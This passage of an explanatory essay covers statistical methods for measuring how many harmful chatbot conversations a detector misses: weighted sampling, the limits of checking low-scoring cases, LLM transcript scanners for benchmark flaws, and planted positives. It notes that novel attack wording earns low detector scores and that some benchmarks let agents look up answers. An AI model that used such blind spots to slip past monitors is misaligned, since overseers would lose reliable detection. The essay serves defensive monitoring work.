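The reviewers can expect to find between four and five missed conversations, about 80 times as many as in a random sample. These conversations are useful in themselves because they show what kind of attack the detector overlooks.

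The estimate of recall is still imprecise. In about seven rounds out of ten, every find comes from the top band, and the reviewers estimate around 8 misses a day instead of the true 20. In the other rounds, one find in a lower band adds 18, 90 or even 900 to that estimate. The estimate of misses is right on average only when these jumps are included, so an operator who dismisses them as outliers will consistently overestimate recall.

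They also let a single labeling mistake greatly distort the estimate. This can also happen with high scores if reviewers read only a few of them. For this reason, *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses an AI model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, sampled a hundred cases from the highest-scoring group. With only fifteen, one report wrongly labeled as a false alarm would have counted as more than 300 and made up most of the estimated false alarms. A second reader should check any conversation labeled harmful that has a large weight.

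Marchant and Rubinstein's general formula implies that, for estimating recall, the best probability of selecting an unflagged case is proportional to the square root of the probability that it is positive. An unflagged conversation that is 100 times as likely as another to be harmful should therefore be only ten times as likely to enter the sample. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so Marchant and Rubinstein's method starts from the detector's scores, labels a small batch, updates its estimates and uses them to draw the next batch.

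Marchant and Rubinstein tested the method on seven datasets, mostly by estimating F1 with 2,000 labels. It had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on six of them. On a task of matching product listings, with over 1,000 negatives for each positive, random sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favored informative cases. The advantage was small where positives were common. None of the datasets had positives as rare as 1 in 10,000.

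Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates what share of views go to posts that break a rule. The chance of selecting a post is proportional to

views × (score^γ + ε)

The small constant ε keeps low-scoring posts in the sample, and γ sets how strongly the system favors high scores. With γ = 1, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores less accurate, the intervals widened by up to 63% but the estimates stayed correct on average, which makes reweighting especially useful to an operator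 whose detector may be getting worse.

Simpler designs help too. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports that reading 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of its recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines score bands with a preference for suspicious cases inside each band. With 100 labels on a handwritten-digit dataset, this was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On another digit dataset, it did worse than favoring suspicious cases without bands. The classifiers in that paper were wrong on 0.4% to 19% of cases, so their errors were much easier to find than misses in the chatbot traffic.

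### What stays hidden among low scores

None of these methods can show that the lowest-scoring conversations are safe. In the example, finding 1,000 harmless conversations in a sample from the bottom band is still consistent with about 2,700 misses a day in that band, a weaker guarantee than 3,000 random conversations would give. If the reviewers followed the same plan for a year, they would read about 39,000 conversations from the band. Even if all of them were harmless, the band could still contain about 70 misses a day, nearly as many as the detector catches.

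This matters because an attacker who finds wording that the detector doesn't recognize at all will get low scores, not scores just under the threshold. A test based on older attacks would put few positives in the bottom band, making that band look unimportant.

*Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025), a study of hate crimes in police records, ran into the same limit. Researchers checked 200 of the 1,458,798 cases that neither the police nor the model had marked as hate crimes, favoring those with higher scores, and found no hate crimes. Even in a plain random sample of 200, finding none would have been consistent with up to about 22,000 hate crimes among the unmarked cases. The study reports the model's F1 as 0.80 ± 0.02, a margin that does not seem to account for this uncertainty.

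A different kind of detector can help search the bottom band, since it may give high scores to conversations that the first one overlooks. User reports and investigations of known attackers can also prove that misses exist, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that there are none.

### The transcript-scanner study

People and AI models that search for misses will overlook some of them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this. It used language models as scanners to look for flaws in benchmarks for AI agents, such as broken tools or answers that the agent could look up. Each scanner reads a transcript, the record of what an agent did on one task.

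They first asked how many clean transcripts it takes to rule out a flaw that affects 5% of them. The calculation extends the rule of three:

1. Let v be the share of transcripts with the flaw and S the reader's sensitivity, or recall. A random transcript then leads to a find with probability vS.
2. The chance that n transcripts lead to no finds is (1 − vS)^n.
3. Setting this chance to 5% gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − vS).

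For human readers they assumed a sensitivity of 80%, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.96), which comes to 74 transcripts. For scanners they assumed 50%, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.975), or 119. They round these to about 75 and 120. (Their figure of 199 scanner-read transcripts for a 2.5% limit is really the answer for 3%. The right number is 239.)

The formula assumes that transcripts are independent and that people check every find, so false alarms do not count. It also assumes that S is known, but the scanners' measured sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the flaw. At 17%, it would take 351 clean transcripts. In the chatbot example, if reviewers recognize 80% of harmful conversations, their 3,000 clean ones would rule out more than about 1,250 misses a day, instead of more than 1,000.

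To measure sensitivity itself, Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 confirmed positives. If a scanner catches 85 of 100, the lower end of the exact interval is 8.5 percentage points below the estimate, compared with 7.0 points under the normal approximation. Finding 100 positives by random sampling would require reading about 1,000 transcripts at a prevalence of 10%, or a million conversations at the chatbot's prevalence.

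They therefore chose transcripts by scanner verdict, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones from each benchmark, and reweighted the results. They still fell short, with 62 confirmed positives for the most common flaw and 10 for the rarest. The GPT-5.4 scanner for ambiguous answer formats caught 14 of the 20 flawed transcripts in the sample, or 70%. Reweighting lowered its estimated sensitivity to 25%, with an interval of 13% to 51%, because each missed transcript represented many more that nobody had read.

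The human graders could see the scanners' verdicts on the test transcripts, which may have made them more likely to agree and so made the scanners look more accurate. The scanners still found real problems. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the plotting code often contained the answer to a question about the plot. Scanners are already useful for finding flaws, but the evidence is much too weak to treat a clean scan as proof that a benchmark is sound.

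### Planted positives

Operators can also add known positives to live traffic and count how many the system catches. Airports have done this for years with X-ray systems that project images of weapons and bombs into pictures of real bags and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

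They found that about 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them. That held only if the images were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them on average. By the standard formula for longer tests, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images. Officers who caught more planted images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted positives measure real detection ability, though an earlier study had found such a link in only one of two datasets.

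For the chatbot service, the operator could use 100 planted conversations to estimate recall to within about nine percentage points, as precisely as with hundreds of thousands of random ones. Planted conversations also test the whole system, including the software that passes conversations to the detector and the people who read the flags. If a model update cut recall from 74% to 37%, as one did in Shire and Kim's tests of probes, a weekly batch of 100 would almost certainly reveal the drop. The operator has to leave planted conversations out of the precision figures and make sure the developer never trains on them.

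Reviewers need this kind of test as much as detectors do. Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in a study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers reportedly stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped it 89% of the time. Planted positives may also keep reviewers alert, because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags.

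The weakness of planted cases is that they can look artificial. Officers in an earlier airport study thought that about a third of the planted images did, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. Harmful conversations that a developer writes or copies from a benchmark may be just as easy to recognize. Recall on planted cases therefore applies only to similar attacks, so the operator should keep adding new kinds, starting with any that reviewers find the detector missed in live traffic.
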